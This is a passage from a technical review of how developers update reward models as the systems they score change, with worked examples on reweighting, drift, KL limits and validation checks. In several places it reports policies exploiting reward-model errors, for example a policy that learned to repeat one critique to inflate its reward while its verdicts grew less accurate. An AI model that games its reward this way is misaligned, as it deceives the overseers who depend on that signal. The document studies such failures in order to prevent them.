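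It would be better to treat old pairs according to where the change occurred. The developer can normally keep them after a change to the component itself or to something upstream, and can relabel the stored queries after a downstream change, as for a test. If even that takes too much compute, it may be enough to drop the pairs for which the two retrievers return different passages. The developer could also add the retriever's name to the LRF's input, so that old and new pairs no longer contradict each other. The LRF would then learn from the old pairs only what holds for both retrievers.

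Some image classifiers that learn from a stream of data keep a small memory of old training images and retrain on them to avoid losing what they learned earlier. *Holistic Continual Learning under Concept Drift with Adaptive Memory Realignment* (Ashrafee, Kozal and colleagues, 2025) tests selective removal from this memory when a class changes its appearance, as when a classifier trained to recognise cats from pictures of kittens is later given pictures of adult cats. The method deletes the old images of the changed class and adds a small number of current ones. On altered versions of four standard image collections, it matched retraining from scratch on newly labelled images, with far less labelled data and computation.

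The parallel with LRFs is only partial. A picture of a kitten is still correctly labelled as a cat, so this change is closer to input shift than to target shift, despite the paper's title. The argument for deleting old examples is stronger when their labels have become false. But Ashrafee and colleagues find the changed classes by comparing the classifier's current and earlier uncertainty, which would not reveal a pure target shift in an LRF. The developer has to use knowledge of the change to work out which pairs are affected.

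### What the theorems prove

Wu and colleagues support the method with two theorems. The first, about a single LRF, states that the LRF that minimises the pairwise loss ranks outputs by their expected global reward, and that the configuration with the highest local reward also has the highest global reward. To get from rankings to configurations, they claim in a lemma that if an LRF ranks outputs correctly for every input, a configuration with a higher average local reward cannot have a lower average global reward.

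That lemma is false. Suppose users ask two questions equally often, and a new prompt makes the rewriter write different queries for both:

| | Change in local reward | Change in expected global reward |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | +3 | +0.1 |
| Question 2 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Average | +1 | −0.2 |

The LRF ranks the queries correctly for both questions, scoring the new query higher for question 1, where it is better, and lower for question 2, where it is worse. A developer who chooses prompts by average local reward will still adopt the new prompt, and the system will get worse. The mistake in the proof is assuming that a higher average local reward means a higher local reward on almost every input.

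The measurements on HotpotQA include a possible case of this. When Wu and colleagues raised the number of retrieved passages from 1 to 3, the average local reward rose from 0.425 to 0.570, but the global reward fell from 0.340 to 0.333. The fall is small enough to be noise, but raising the local reward by a third brought no visible benefit. The two rewards agreed better over the whole range, with the local reward highest at 5 passages and the global reward highest at 10.

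An LRF that minimises the loss exactly avoids the problem if label errors follow the Bradley–Terry pattern, because it is then a positive multiple of q, the expected global reward. The pattern that Wu and colleagues assume is that the label marks output y as better than y′ with probability σ( α(q(x, y) − q(x, y′)) ), where α is a positive constant. The LRF with the lowest loss then satisfies

r(x, y) − r(x, y′) = α( q(x, y) − q(x, y′) ).

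Differences in local reward are now proportional to differences in global reward, with the same α for every input, so their averages are proportional too. With α = 10, the local rewards for the two questions would change by +1 and −5, an average of −2, so the developer would correctly reject the new prompt.

The LRF learns these sizes from the errors in the labels. Labels are wrong more often when two outputs are nearly equal, so the proportion of wrong labels indicates how large the gap is. If every label were right, the pairs would show only which output is better. Any LRF that ranked every pair correctly, even one with the misleading proportions in the table, could then bring its loss close to zero by multiplying its scores by a large number. Running more rollouts per output reduces the number of wrong labels, which makes the rankings more reliable but leaves less information about sizes.

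Errors from rollouts do not quite follow the assumed pattern either. Suppose one pair of queries leads to a correct answer with probabilities 0.50 and 0.34, and another with probabilities 0.95 and 0.79, a gap of 0.16 in both cases. With eight rollouts per query and ties broken at random, the label is right about 74% of the time for the first pair and 83% for the second, because results vary less when the probability is near 0 or 1. An LRF fitted to these labels would make the score difference about one and a half times as large for the second pair, although the difference in global reward is the same.

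The second theorem is that Optimas converges to a point where no change to one component alone can raise the global reward. This holds under some technical conditions, including that each component has a single best configuration for any given configuration of the others. Such a point need not be the best overall. Suppose the keyword retriever gives a correct answer 80% of the time with terse queries and 30% with full sentences, while the new retriever does so 60% of the time with terse queries and 90% with full sentences. A system with the keyword retriever and terse queries is at such a point. Replacing only the retriever lowers accuracy to 60%, and changing only the queries lowers it to 30%, so even perfect LRFs would never lead the developer to the combination that scores 90%.

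The proof assumes that in every round the developer sets one component to the configuration that maximises the global reward while the others stay fixed. Maximising the local reward does this only if the component's LRF is correct for the system as it stands in that round. The theorem therefore assumes that adaptation fully realigns the LRF every time, and it gives no estimate of how many new pairs this would take or what happens when 10 are too few.

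## Updating a reward model as the model it scores is trained

Optimas updates an LRF after a component has changed, which may happen only a few times in a run. But a policy trained against a reward model changes at every training step. For a reward model that scores finished responses, this is input shift, so the old labels stay correct but apply to responses that the policy writes less and less often.

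The most direct remedy is to ask people to compare the new responses. For Llama 2, a family of open chat models from 2023, Touvron and colleagues at Meta collected more than a million human comparisons in weekly batches. Before each new round of tuning, they gathered comparisons of outputs from the latest version of the chat model, because a reward model not trained on such outputs quickly lost accuracy on them. Few developers can afford to copy this, and if training continues while they wait for a batch, the policy's outputs will have changed again by the time it arrives.

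Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) propose a method called OCRM in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. It retrains the reward model on the preference pairs already collected, but gives some pairs more weight than others.

### Why the first fit stops being the best

Let L₁(r) be the average pairwise loss of reward model r on responses from the first policy, which wrote the training pairs, and L_t(r) its average loss on responses from the policy at training step t. With unlimited data, ordinary training finds r₁, the model with the lowest L₁ among all those the network can represent. The later policy needs r_t, the model with the lowest L_t. It follows from this definition that

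L_t(r₁) ≥ L_t(r_t).

If the network could represent people's preferences exactly, one function would minimise both losses and the two sides would be equal. A network that can't must make some errors, and training puts them where they add least to the loss, on responses that the first policy rarely wrote. More data from the first policy does not change this. The gap should be smaller for a reward model that is much larger than its policy, which may be one reason Agnihotri and Kapoor's fixed model stayed accurate.

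Ackermann and colleagues illustrate the problem with a toy task. The policy picks a point in a square, the true reward has many peaks, and the reward model is a network with only four hidden units. The reward model ranked points accurately near the first policy's choices but became less accurate as the policy moved away from them, and the true reward rose at first and then fell. When they reweighted the old data and retrained the reward model after every 200,000 samples, the policy came close to the optimum in three stages, whereas it stagnated with a fixed reward model.

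### Reweighting old pairs

Write π₁(y|x) for the probability that the first policy gives response y to prompt x, and π_t(y|x) for the later policy's probability. The importance weight of a preference pair is

w = [ π_t(y⁺|x) × π_t(y⁻|x) ] / [ π₁(y⁺|x) × π₁(y⁻|x) ].

If the developer multiplies each old pair's loss by its weight, the average over the old pairs estimates L_t instead of L₁. This requires no new labels, because the developer has both policies and can calculate the probabilities.

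In the example of the loosened filter, the weights come from a change in the questions rather than in the policy. They are 0.5 for questions that need a short answer and 3 for the rest. Of 100 old pairs, the 80 that favour the short answer now count as 40, and the 20 that favour the long one count as 60. The refitted LRF scores long answers higher and is right on 60% of the new inputs instead of 40%, which is the same result as retraining on newly labelled pairs.

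Reweighting makes the data less informative, however. A common measure of how many equally weighted examples a weighted set is worth is

effective number = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

Here the weights add up to 100 and their squares add up to 80 × 0.25 + 20 × 9 = 200, so the 100 old pairs carry about as much information as 100² / 200 = 50 equally weighted pairs. The refitted preference for long answers depends mainly on the 20 pairs with a weight of 3, so a few wrong labels among them could reverse it.

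The error bound for OCRM expresses the same cost. If no weight exceeds W and no pair's loss exceeds B, then with probability at least 1 − δ the retrained model r satisfies

L_t(r) − L_t(r_t) ≤ 4W × (complexity) + W × B × √( (2/N) × ln(2/δ) ),

where N is the number of pairs. The complexity term measures how well the network could fit random labels. For ordinary networks with limited weights it shrinks towards zero as N grows, so the retrained model approaches the best one available for the later policy. With equal weights and no change of policy, the same bound holds with W = 1. In the filter example W is 3, so if both terms shrink with the square root of N, the developer needs nine times as many pairs for the same guarantee. The effective number suggests that twice as many would do, since the bound allows for the worst case.

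Weights for whole responses become unmanageable because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so small changes multiply. If training makes every token in two 50-token responses 10% more likely, the pair's weight is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 14,000. If the logarithms of the weights follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3, which is modest for responses of this length, the 278,496 pairs that Ackermann and colleagues used for each reward model would carry as much information as about 34 equally weighted pairs.

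Language models give every response a probability above zero, so they formally satisfy the requirement that anything seen in use could have appeared in the training data. But a response with a probability of one in a trillion will not be in the training data, and weights can only be applied to pairs that are in it.

### Why the weights cannot repair target shift

The weight w is the probability of finding a particular labelled pair in the data under the later policy, divided by the same probability under the first policy. Each probability is the product of four factors: the frequency of the prompt, the policy's probability for each of the two responses, and the probability that the annotator prefers the first response to the second. The prompts and annotators are the same under both policies, so their factors cancel and only the policies' probabilities for the responses remain.

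After target shift, the annotator's factor no longer cancels. Suppose the terse query won 80% of its comparisons with the full sentence under the keyword retriever and wins 20% under the new one. The correct weights are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for the old pairs that mark the terse query as better and 0.8/0.2 = 4 for those that mark the full sentence as better. The formula gives both a weight of 1, because the rewriter writes the same queries as before. To find the correct weights, the developer would have to label new comparisons, which could train the LRF directly. If the terse query had won every old comparison, no weights would help, because the data would contain no pair with the label that is now correct.

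### Retraining in stages

In theory, the developer should retrain the reward model after every policy update. That would take far too much computation, so Ackermann and colleagues divide training into two or three stages. In each stage, they train a reward model on the original pairs, weighted for the current policy, and then train the policy against it with PPO on 100,000 responses.

They also change how PPO limits the policy. The usual method subtracts a penalty from the reward, and the penalty grows as the policy moves away from a reference policy, normally the first one. This keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is accurate. After reweighting, the reward model should be accurate around the current policy, so they make that policy the new reference at the start of each stage. They also reset PPO's value network, which predicts how much reward to expect. The network takes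 about 20,000 responses to become accurate again, which may be why shorter stages gave worse results.

The experiments use an 8-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judgement, both to label the pairs used to train a much smaller reward model and to evaluate the trained policy. The tasks are summarising Reddit posts and answering short chatbot requests. The table gives the percentage of responses that the large model preferred to the dataset's reference responses.

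| Method | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | Chatbot, Pythia 1B | Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 17.8 | 31.6 | 28.1 | 27.5 | 12.5 | 39.3 |
| DPO | 43.7 | 76.1 | 64.8 | 70.3 | 12.4 | 67.6 |
| Weighted Preference Optimization | 47.0 | 77.1 | 64.5 | 71.5 | 10.9 | 64.5 |
| Fixed reward model | 62.9 | 80.5 | 47.3 | 64.9 | 21.3 | 66.1 |
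| Reward Learning on Policy | 57.1 | 72.8 | – | – | 23.6 | 60.8 |
| OCRM, two stages | 71.4 | 87.7 | 63.4 | 78.6 | 25.3 | 68.5 |
| OCRM, three stages | 73.6 | 89.6 | 75.4 | 79.8 | 24.5 | 69.5 |

Weighted Preference Optimization multiplies the DPO loss by the current policy's probabilities without dividing by the first policy's, which would be correct only if the first policy gave every response the same probability. Reward Learning on Policy, which Lang, Huang and Li proposed in 2024, retrains the reward model on new responses with artificial labels. Ackermann and colleagues found no public code, so they wrote their own version. It samples ten responses to each prompt and groups those that have the same meaning. If the largest group has at least four responses, it labels one of them as preferred and a response from another group as rejected.

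The first column averages three runs, and its gain from 62.9% to 73.6% is large compared with the standard deviations of 2.7 and 1.7 points. The other columns report single runs, so the chatbot gains of about three points could be partly luck. On summaries, the comparison of OCRM with the fixed reward model is reasonably fair, because three stages of OCRM use the same 300,000 generated responses as the fixed model's run. With Pythia 1B, the whole OCRM run took 653 minutes, compared with 549 for the fixed model's. When GPT-4.1 nano, a small commercial model, replaced the large reward model as both labeller and judge, the policy's win rate on summaries was 57.0% with the fixed reward model and 70.4% with OCRM.

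The results say less about importance weighting than they seem to, because Ackermann and colleagues flattened the weights almost completely in the language experiments. They replaced w with

[ w / (0.9 + 0.1w) ]^0.001.

The fraction in brackets can't exceed 10, so the flattened weight can't exceed 10^0.001, or about 1.002. A pair of 50-token responses in which every token became 63% less likely would still have a weight of 0.90. If the developer flattened the weights in the filter example this way, the 80 old pairs would count as 79.95 and the 20 others as 20.02, so the LRF would still prefer short answers. As the weights approach 1, the method becomes ordinary training on the old pairs, which it was meant to correct.

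In an ablation with single runs on summaries, the policy scored 59.6% with a fixed reward model and the original reference, 67.5% with a fixed reward model and a new reference at each stage, and 71.7% with the full method in three stages. Moving the reference accounts for almost eight of the twelve points gained. The other four may come from the slight reweighting or from the retraining itself. A second reward model fitted to the same data can have different errors, so a policy that had learned to exploit the first model's errors could no longer benefit from them. A run that retrained with all weights equal to 1 would separate these explanations, but the published experiments don't include one. The policy did no better with the weakest flattening tested, an exponent of 0.03, than with an exponent of 0.001.

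The toy task, where the weights were not flattened, is the best evidence for importance weighting itself. The language experiments better support moving the reference and retraining the reward model.

### Learning from the policy's new responses

Reweighting can only use responses that the first policy wrote. The developer can instead train the reward model on responses from the current policy, which are plentiful because reinforcement learning generates them anyway, but will need labels for them.

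*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes R2M, a method that uses no outside labels. R2M gives the reward model access to the policy's hidden states, the lists of numbers that a language model computes for each token in a text. An added module extracts information from these states and combines it with the reward model's own representation of the response. At first only the reward model's representation is used, and the hidden states gain influence as training goes on. Because these states change as the policy changes, they are meant to let the reward model take account of the policy it is scoring.

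After each policy update, R2M treats the highest- and lowest-scored responses to each prompt as a preference pair. It trains only the added module and the final scoring layer on these pairs, so the update takes little extra time. A second term in the loss trains the reward model to score one of the responses to each prompt well above the others.

Huang and colleagues combined R2M with RLOO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares each response with other responses to the same prompt. The chat column gives the share of responses from a policy built on Llama 3 8B that an automatic judge preferred to a standard model's, corrected for length. The other column gives the win rate for summaries from a Pythia 2.8B policy.

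| Reward model | Chat | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, fixed | 28.4% | 75.3% |
| Ordinary, scoring layer updated on its own labels | 31.0% | 66.9% |
| R2M without updates | 24.4% | 50.6% |
| R2M | 34.5% | 81.6% |

The third row, the ablation without updating, is weaker evidence for updates than it looks. Without updates, the added module is never trained to use the hidden states, so what it passes to the scoring layer is close to noise. Replacing the hidden states with random numbers gave a similar chat result, 25.4%. The ordinary fixed reward model is a better baseline, and R2M beats it by about six points on both tasks. The second row uses labels from the reward model's own scores but no hidden states. This helps a little on chat and hurts on summaries, so the hidden states must contribute something that the labels don't.

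The next two methods obtain labels from outside the reward model. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a policy that acts as a judge, a language model that reads two responses, writes a critique and gives a verdict on which is better. Because there are only two possible verdicts, the judge can be right by luck. On the researchers' test set, 26% of the correct verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a strong commercial model, came with a flawed critique. To reward good critiques as well as correct verdicts, they train a reward model called MetaRM to recognise good critiques.

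MetaRM's labels come from critiques that people have already written. A person's critique concerns the two responses being compared, so it remains valid however the policy's own critiques change. At every training step, another language model, GPT-5 mini, measures how closely the policy's new critique matches the main points of the human one. The same human critiques thus supply new labels throughout training, provided that the automatic comparison is reliable. In a small check, GPT-5 mini agreed with human judgement on 42 of 49 critiques. Wang and colleagues update MetaRM on the new labels and then use it to score critiques of response pairs without human critiques. In the main experiment, only 36,255 of the 164,062 training examples had human critiques.

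The ablation used a MetaRM that was trained before the run and then left fixed. Its accuracy on held-out examples started at about the same level as the updated version's, then gradually fell, while the updated version stayed accurate. This directly shows that a reward model can drift as its policy trains. The judge trained with the updated MetaRM also did better on several benchmarks. Although only half of its examples had human critiques, it did about as well as a judge that learned from critiques on every example. MetaRM starts from the same model as the judge it scores, so it lacks the size advantage that Agnihotri and Kapoor's reward model had.

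Rewarding critiques improved the final judge modestly. A 7-billion-parameter judge averaged 61.6% accuracy on seven benchmarks when training rewarded only correct verdicts. Wang and colleagues report an average of 64.8% when training also rewarded critiques, but the seven scores they list average 63.4%. Rewarding critiques also made each training step take 26% longer.

### When the correct score depends on the policy

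The input-shift analysis does not apply to a reward model that scores partial solutions by their chance of success. If the current policy finishes the solutions, training the policy changes the correct score for a given partial solution, just as replacing the completer would. Importance weights can't correct this target shift.

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, train a reward model of this kind, IPVRM, for mathematics. At each training step, the policy writes several new solutions to each problem and a program checks the final answers. Each partial solution receives the label of the full solution it led to. These labels are noisy, because a good start can still lead to a wrong answer, but they describe the current policy and require no annotators. An LRF could learn in the same way from the global reward of the current system's runs.

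In an experiment with a policy built on Llama 3.2 1B, simply training the reward model on these labels soon made its accuracy collapse towards chance, and the policy ended up worse than one trained with a fixed reward model. Gao and colleagues attribute the collapse to an imbalance between right and wrong solutions. On an easy problem, nearly all the solutions are right, so a reward model can lower its loss by giving every solution a high score, without learning to tell right from wrong ones.

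They correct this in two ways. Suppose 90% of the solutions to a problem are right. The first correction weights each right solution by 0.1 and each wrong one by 0.9, so the two groups have equal total weight. The second adds ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, to the score when calculating the loss. The reward model then learns little from another right answer to this problem and a lot from a wrong one. Either correction alone prevented the collapse and beat the fixed reward model, and using both worked best. With a policy built on Qwen3 0.6B, the average score on five sets of problems was 15.4% without the corrections and 16.7% with them. That test did not include a fixed reward model.

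Gao and colleagues also ran into extreme importance weights. IPVRM computes its score by comparing probabilities from two language models, the trained reward model and a reference. If the reference is the policy from before reinforcement learning, their analysis requires weights that become more variable as the current policy moves away from it. Using the current policy as the reference sets all these weights to 1. This change raised the average score from 15.2% to 16.7% with Qwen3 0.6B and from 3.8% to 4.8% with Llama 3.2 1B.

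### Can a reward model drift along with its policy?

Updating a reward model on the policy's new responses removes one source of error but can introduce another. Suppose a reward model slightly overrates long responses. The policy learns to write longer ones, and the highest-scored response in each group is usually one of the longest. If the reward model labels its own training pairs, it will learn that longer is better, and its next scores will push the policy further in the same direction. Its accuracy on its own labels would stay close to perfect, so that measure wouldn't reveal the error. If the reward model were fixed, the error would at least stay the same while the developer looked for it.

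Labels based on the policy's most common answer have a similar weakness. Suppose the policy gives one of two answers to a question and is wrong 60% of the time. Among ten samples, the wrong answer will be more common 63% of the time, the right answer will be more common 17% of the time, and the two will otherwise tie. Training on these labels would make a frequent mistake more frequent. This may explain why Reward Learning on Policy did worse than a fixed reward model on summaries, although it grouped similar summaries there rather than identical answers. A flaw in the reimplementation may also be the cause. The method's results also varied widely between runs (standard deviation 9.7 points).

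One reply is that a reward model labels pairs more accurately when their scores are far apart. Suppose its scores and the true quality of responses follow a joint normal distribution, and it ranks 72% of random pairs correctly. The highest-scored of four responses will then be better than the lowest-scored roughly 86% of the time, so training on such pairs can teach the reward model something. But this calculation assumes that its errors are random. If it consistently overrates length, that bias will affect the extreme pairs most.

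The part of R2M's loss that favours one clear winner doesn't distinguish the two cases either. Huang and colleagues argue that it amplifies only real differences because random errors in the scores average out over many groups, but a consistent preference for length would not average out. They also note that R2M gives higher rewards and lets the policy move further from its starting point, but both would also happen if the reward model had drifted along with its policy.

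Their tests against outside labels are more convincing. On held-out preference pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, the ordinary reward model ranked 72.3% correctly, while R2M ranked 77.4% or 78.6% after training, depending on the policy. An outside judge also preferred the resulting policies. These tests detected no drift in R2M. But the held-out pairs are fixed, and a reward model can improve on them while becoming less accurate on the unusual responses its policy has learned to write. Only fresh outside labels for the current policy's responses would reveal that.

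A second reply is to keep part of the signal independent of the reward model. OCRM never changes a label, so the policy can affect how much an old comparison counts but not which response is labeled better. Gao and colleagues use checked answers both to update IPVRM and as part of the policy's reward, so the policy is still rewarded for correct answers if IPVRM is wrong. Wang and colleagues give a critique credit only if its verdict is correct. When they removed this rule, the similarity between the policy's critiques and the human ones stopped improving late in training and sometimes fell.

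The policy could still exploit MetaRM even though MetaRM learned from outside labels. In longer runs, the policy learned to repeat the same critique. Its reward for critiques rose while its verdicts became less accurate, because the automatic comparison with the human critique gave credit for the repetition. Updating MetaRM could not help, since it was learning from that same comparison. Wang and colleagues had to change the comparison's instructions to check for repeated arguments first.

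They also warn that their method may not work for open-ended tasks that have neither human critiques nor verifiable answers. A developer training a policy on such a task can reweight or reuse old comparisons, accept the risk of self-made labels, or pay people to compare the new responses, as the Llama 2 team did.

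## Limiting changes and deciding when to retrain from scratch

All the updating methods described so far repair a reward model after the outputs it scores, or their correct scores, have changed. A developer can also limit these changes so that the reward model stays in the range where it is accurate and needs less repair.

### Keeping each step small

Wu and colleagues state this limit as a condition on every round of Optimas. The developer looks for the configuration v with the highest average local reward, subject to

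d(v, v_old) ≤ δ,

where d measures the distance between two configurations and δ is the largest move allowed. In practice they don't set δ, because weights, prompts and numerical settings have no common unit of distance. They take a small fixed number of optimisation steps per round instead, three by default. This limits distance only indirectly, since a prompt optimiser can rewrite a whole prompt in one step.

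For a policy, the usual limit is the penalty on distance from the original policy. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give the standard objective as

average reward − β × KL(π, π_ref).

Here π is the policy, π_ref is the original policy, and KL is the average of ln(π/π_ref) over the policy's own responses. The policy that maximizes this objective gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref × e^(r/β). Suppose the original policy writes long answers 10% of the time and the reward model wrongly scores them 1 point above short ones. The trained policy then writes long answers 23% of the time with β = 1 and 94% of the time with β = 0.2. A smaller β lets the same scoring error move the policy further from the original.

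A reward model can become inaccurate even when the KL is small. Suppose the policy now gives one kind of response 1% of the time, and the original policy gave it once in a million responses. This adds less than 0.1 to the KL. But if the original policy generated the training data, C, the factor that bounds the damage from input shift, rises from 1 to about 10.

Limiting how much one component changes also protects the LRFs upstream of it. Suppose that, for every input, an update changes the probability of any set of the answering model's outputs by at most 0.1, and that the global reward lies between 0 and 1. The correct score of a query can then change by at most 0.1, so two queries can switch order only if their correct scores were within 0.2 of each other. A KL divergence of at most 0.02 between the old and new answering models on every input is enough to guarantee the 0.1 limit on probabilities.

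### Swapping one model for another

Both limits depend on small changes being possible. In the medical system of Wu and colleagues, two components choose among seven commercial language models with no intermediate options, so a swap takes one step however different the models are. Numerical settings can also jump. The HotpotQA system may go from 1 retrieved passage to 25 in a single update.

The KL penalty works no better. Computing the KL between two language models requires their output probabilities, which a provider may not supply. The KL can also be large merely because the models word the same answer differently. For a retriever that always returns the same passages for a query, the KL is infinite if the new retriever returns different ones.

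A developer can swap retrievers gradually by sending a share λ of the queries to the new one. In the earlier example, terse queries succeed 80% of the time with the old retriever and 60% with the new one, while full sentences go from 30% to 90%. The correct scores are then 0.8 − 0.2λ for terse queries and 0.3 + 0.6λ for full sentences, which are equal at λ = 0.625. The old LRF therefore ranks these two queries correctly until the new retriever handles 62.5% of the traffic, and by then the developer will have runs to make new pairs from. However, the developer has to keep both retrievers running, and other pairs of queries may change order sooner.

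### The check on final results

The last safeguard in Optimas, the validation check, doesn't require a distance measure. It also doesn't use the LRFs, so it can catch a bad change that an inaccurate LRF scored highly.

Its weakness is that Wu and colleagues run it on only 20 inputs and accept any gain in the total global reward. The table shows how often three kinds of change would pass if every answer is either right or wrong. The last column uses a stricter rule that requires the new configuration to get at least three more inputs right.

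| True effect of the change | Passes with any gain | Passes with a gain of three or more |
|---|---|---|
| Improves 15% of inputs, worsens 5% | 78% | 39% |
| Improves 10%, worsens 10% | 40% | 10% |
| Improves 5%, worsens 15% | 9% | 1% |

A change that does nothing on average passes 40% of the time. Accepting it is still harmful because it alters what the other LRFs receive or ought to predict, and the developer has to run another update. The stricter rule stops most such changes but also rejects most real improvements. Using 100 inputs cuts the pass rate for the harmful change to about 1%, but raises it to 46% for the neutral one, since ties become rarer. To reject neutral changes without losing good ones, the developer needs to use more inputs and require a minimum margin of improvement.

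Reusing the same 20 inputs makes the problem worse, and Wu and colleagues selected every configuration on the same 20, for Optimas as well as for DSPy and TextGrad. Suppose the system is right on half of all possible inputs and on 10 of these 20. Each proposed change makes right answers wrong and wrong answers right on a random fifth of the inputs, so true accuracy stays at 50%. After seven checks, the number made on the Amazon system, the developer will have accepted at least one useless change 97% of the time. The configuration kept at the end gets an average of 13.2 of the 20 right, so the validation score rises from 50% to 66% by luck alone.

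Later changes must then beat the inflated score. A change that really adds ten points passes about 80% of the time at the start, but only 58% once luck has raised the score to 13. The developer can avoid this by using new inputs for each check, but must then run the old configuration on them too. The 250 validation questions in the HotpotQA data are enough for 12 checks with 20 new questions each.

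### Leaving the reward model alone, updating it or starting again

After accepting a change, the developer has to decide what to do about each affected reward model. The best choice depends on how many old labels are still correct and how well the old pairs cover the new cases.

| Effect of the change | Old pairs | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none, such as a retriever that returns the same passages for nearly every query | Still correct and representative | Leave the reward model alone |
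| Small input shift | Still correct | Incremental retraining, with old pairs mixed in |
| Large input shift | Still correct, but few resemble the new cases | Collect many new pairs and train afresh on old and new together |
| Target shift in a known minority of pairs | Some labels false | Relabel or delete those pairs, then retrain incrementally |
| Target shift in most pairs | Many labels false | Full retraining |
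| New definition of the global reward | Labels may be false | Rescore stored final outputs if a program can do it, then train afresh |

The third and last rows show that retraining from scratch does not always require a full new dataset. If only the global reward has changed and the developer kept the final outputs of the old rollouts, they can relabel those outputs without any new runs.

Where new labels do take runs, the Amazon system illustrates the trade-off, with 120 runs for full retraining and 20 for a small update by the count of Wu and colleagues. Suppose a fraction f of the small updates fail to restore accuracy and the developer follows each failure with full retraining. The average cost per change is

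20 + 120f,

which is less than 120 as long as f is below 5/6. If all five updates failed, the developer would spend 700 runs, 100 more than on five full retrainings, and lose the whole saving. The true number of runs per pair may be higher, as explained earlier, but that raises both costs in proportion and leaves the break-even point where it is.

This calculation assumes that the developer can tell which updates failed. Distinguishing 70% accuracy from 78% takes about 220 pairs, or 440 runs at two per pair, which is more than three full retrainings take. Testing every update therefore makes no sense in a system this small. Retraining fully at every fifth change without testing would take fewer runs, at 200 per five changes.

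For a large reward model, however, testing takes far fewer labels than collecting new training data. *HPSv3++*, discussed below, collected 212,000 preference pairs for one update to an image reward model, about a thousand times as many as a 220-pair test uses. When people supply the labels, testing also costs much less in wages, so a developer with a large dataset should nearly always test before replacing it.

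### How small updates go wrong

Continued training can make a reward model better on the new pairs but worse elsewhere, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. *FLoRA* (2025) demonstrates this with a simulated robot that closes a drawer. After fine-tuning on a small set of preferences about movement style, the reward model gave high scores in only a narrow range of situations. A policy trained with this reward model learned to avoid the left side of the drawer.

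In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) trained a new reward model instead of updating the old one. They searched for responses that the old model scored wrongly, such as harmless answers with low scores, made corrected preference pairs from them, and trained the new model on these and the original pairs. The new model kept the old one's accuracy on ordinary test pairs and was harder to mislead with altered responses, such as ones with misspelled harmful words. The original pairs were still valid, so the result suggests that retraining from scratch on old and new pairs can work after input shift, though it doesn't show that this works better than continued training.

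Continued training can also go well if it uses the old data. *HPSv3++* (2026) extends HPSv3, a reward model for generated images, to pictures from a newer generator. At each step, the method computes the update that the new pairs call for and the update that a batch of old pairs calls for. If the two conflict, it removes the conflicting part:

g = g_new − [ (g_new · g_old) / ‖g_old‖² ] × g_old.

For example, if the old pairs would move the model by (1, 0) and the new ones by (−0.5, 1), the model moves by (0, 1). After this stage, accuracy on the old benchmark was about 77.5%, compared with about 77% for the original HPSv3, so there was no sign of forgetting. But the developers had also switched to a newer underlying model, which may have offset some loss. The method preserves what the model learned from the old labels, so after target shift it would also preserve anything that had become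 wrong.

The evidence on whether developers can predict how much an update will make a model forget is conflicting, and it comes from policies rather than reward models. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that forgetting closely follows the KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) finds that this holds only when the old and new tasks are similar. In its experiments on models that process images and text, a KL penalty didn't prevent forgetting and made new tasks harder to learn. The developer of an LRF can measure forgetting directly, without running the system, by setting aside some old pairs whose labels are still correct and scoring them after each update.

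Losses too small to notice can add up over many updates. Suppose each update removes 5% of an LRF's advantage over guessing on cases outside the new batch. If its accuracy on those cases starts at 78%, it falls to 76.6% after one update, 72% after five and 67% after ten. Detecting the first loss would take about 7,000 fresh pairs. The developer should therefore compare each version with the last fully trained one, because the loss since the previous version may be too small to notice.

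Errors don't always accumulate when a reward model is retrained repeatedly. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) retrained reward models on updated feedback and found that over-optimisation tended to decrease from round to round. Some policies did not recover from over-optimisation in the early rounds, depending on how they were initialised for the next round. In *Fake it till You Make it* (2025), an image reward model also improved with every round, though by less each time. The first method used feedback as an outside standard in every round, and the second used a fixed set of target images. Wang and colleagues warn in their survey of reward hacking that without an outside standard, a policy and its evaluator often develop the same blind spots.

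None of these experiments involves a compound system, and few studies examine long sequences of updates. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of learning from rewards, notes that current methods often assume a fixed reward model. *Thomson* (2026), which covers continual training of language models, leaves open whether drift builds up over repeated rounds until it becomes necessary to return to a fresh model.

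A third problem is that the scale of the scores can change between versions even if the rankings don't. When *HPSv3++* learned from the newer generator's images, the standard deviation of its scores among images for the same prompt rose from 2.79 to 5.63. For an older generator, it rose only from 3.53 to 3.65. Some of the increase may reflect more accurate scoring of real differences, but doubling the scores still has the same effect on a policy as halving β. In the example with β = 1, the share of long answers would rise from 23% to 45%. Optimas has the same problem when it picks settings with probability proportional to e^r. If two options are 1 point apart, doubling the scores raises the chance of picking the higher-scored one from 73% to 88%.

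An LRF's scale can change just because the developer runs more rollouts per output, since cleaner labels lead to larger score differences. The developer can correct for this by scoring a fixed set of reference outputs with the old and new versions, then rescaling the new scores to match the old average and spread. Stored scores also need updating. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores*, trained simulated robots on stored experience and recalculated all the stored rewards after every reward-model update. Otherwise the robots would have learned from a mixture of old and new scores.

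### Updating on a schedule or on a trigger

A developer can update a reward model at fixed intervals or only when there is a sign of trouble. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches using a method called RACE. In RACE, Qwen3-8B serves as the policy and also writes a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, for each prompt. A second, frozen model scores responses against the rubric to produce the reward. Training alternates between improving Qwen3-8B's responses and improving its rubrics.

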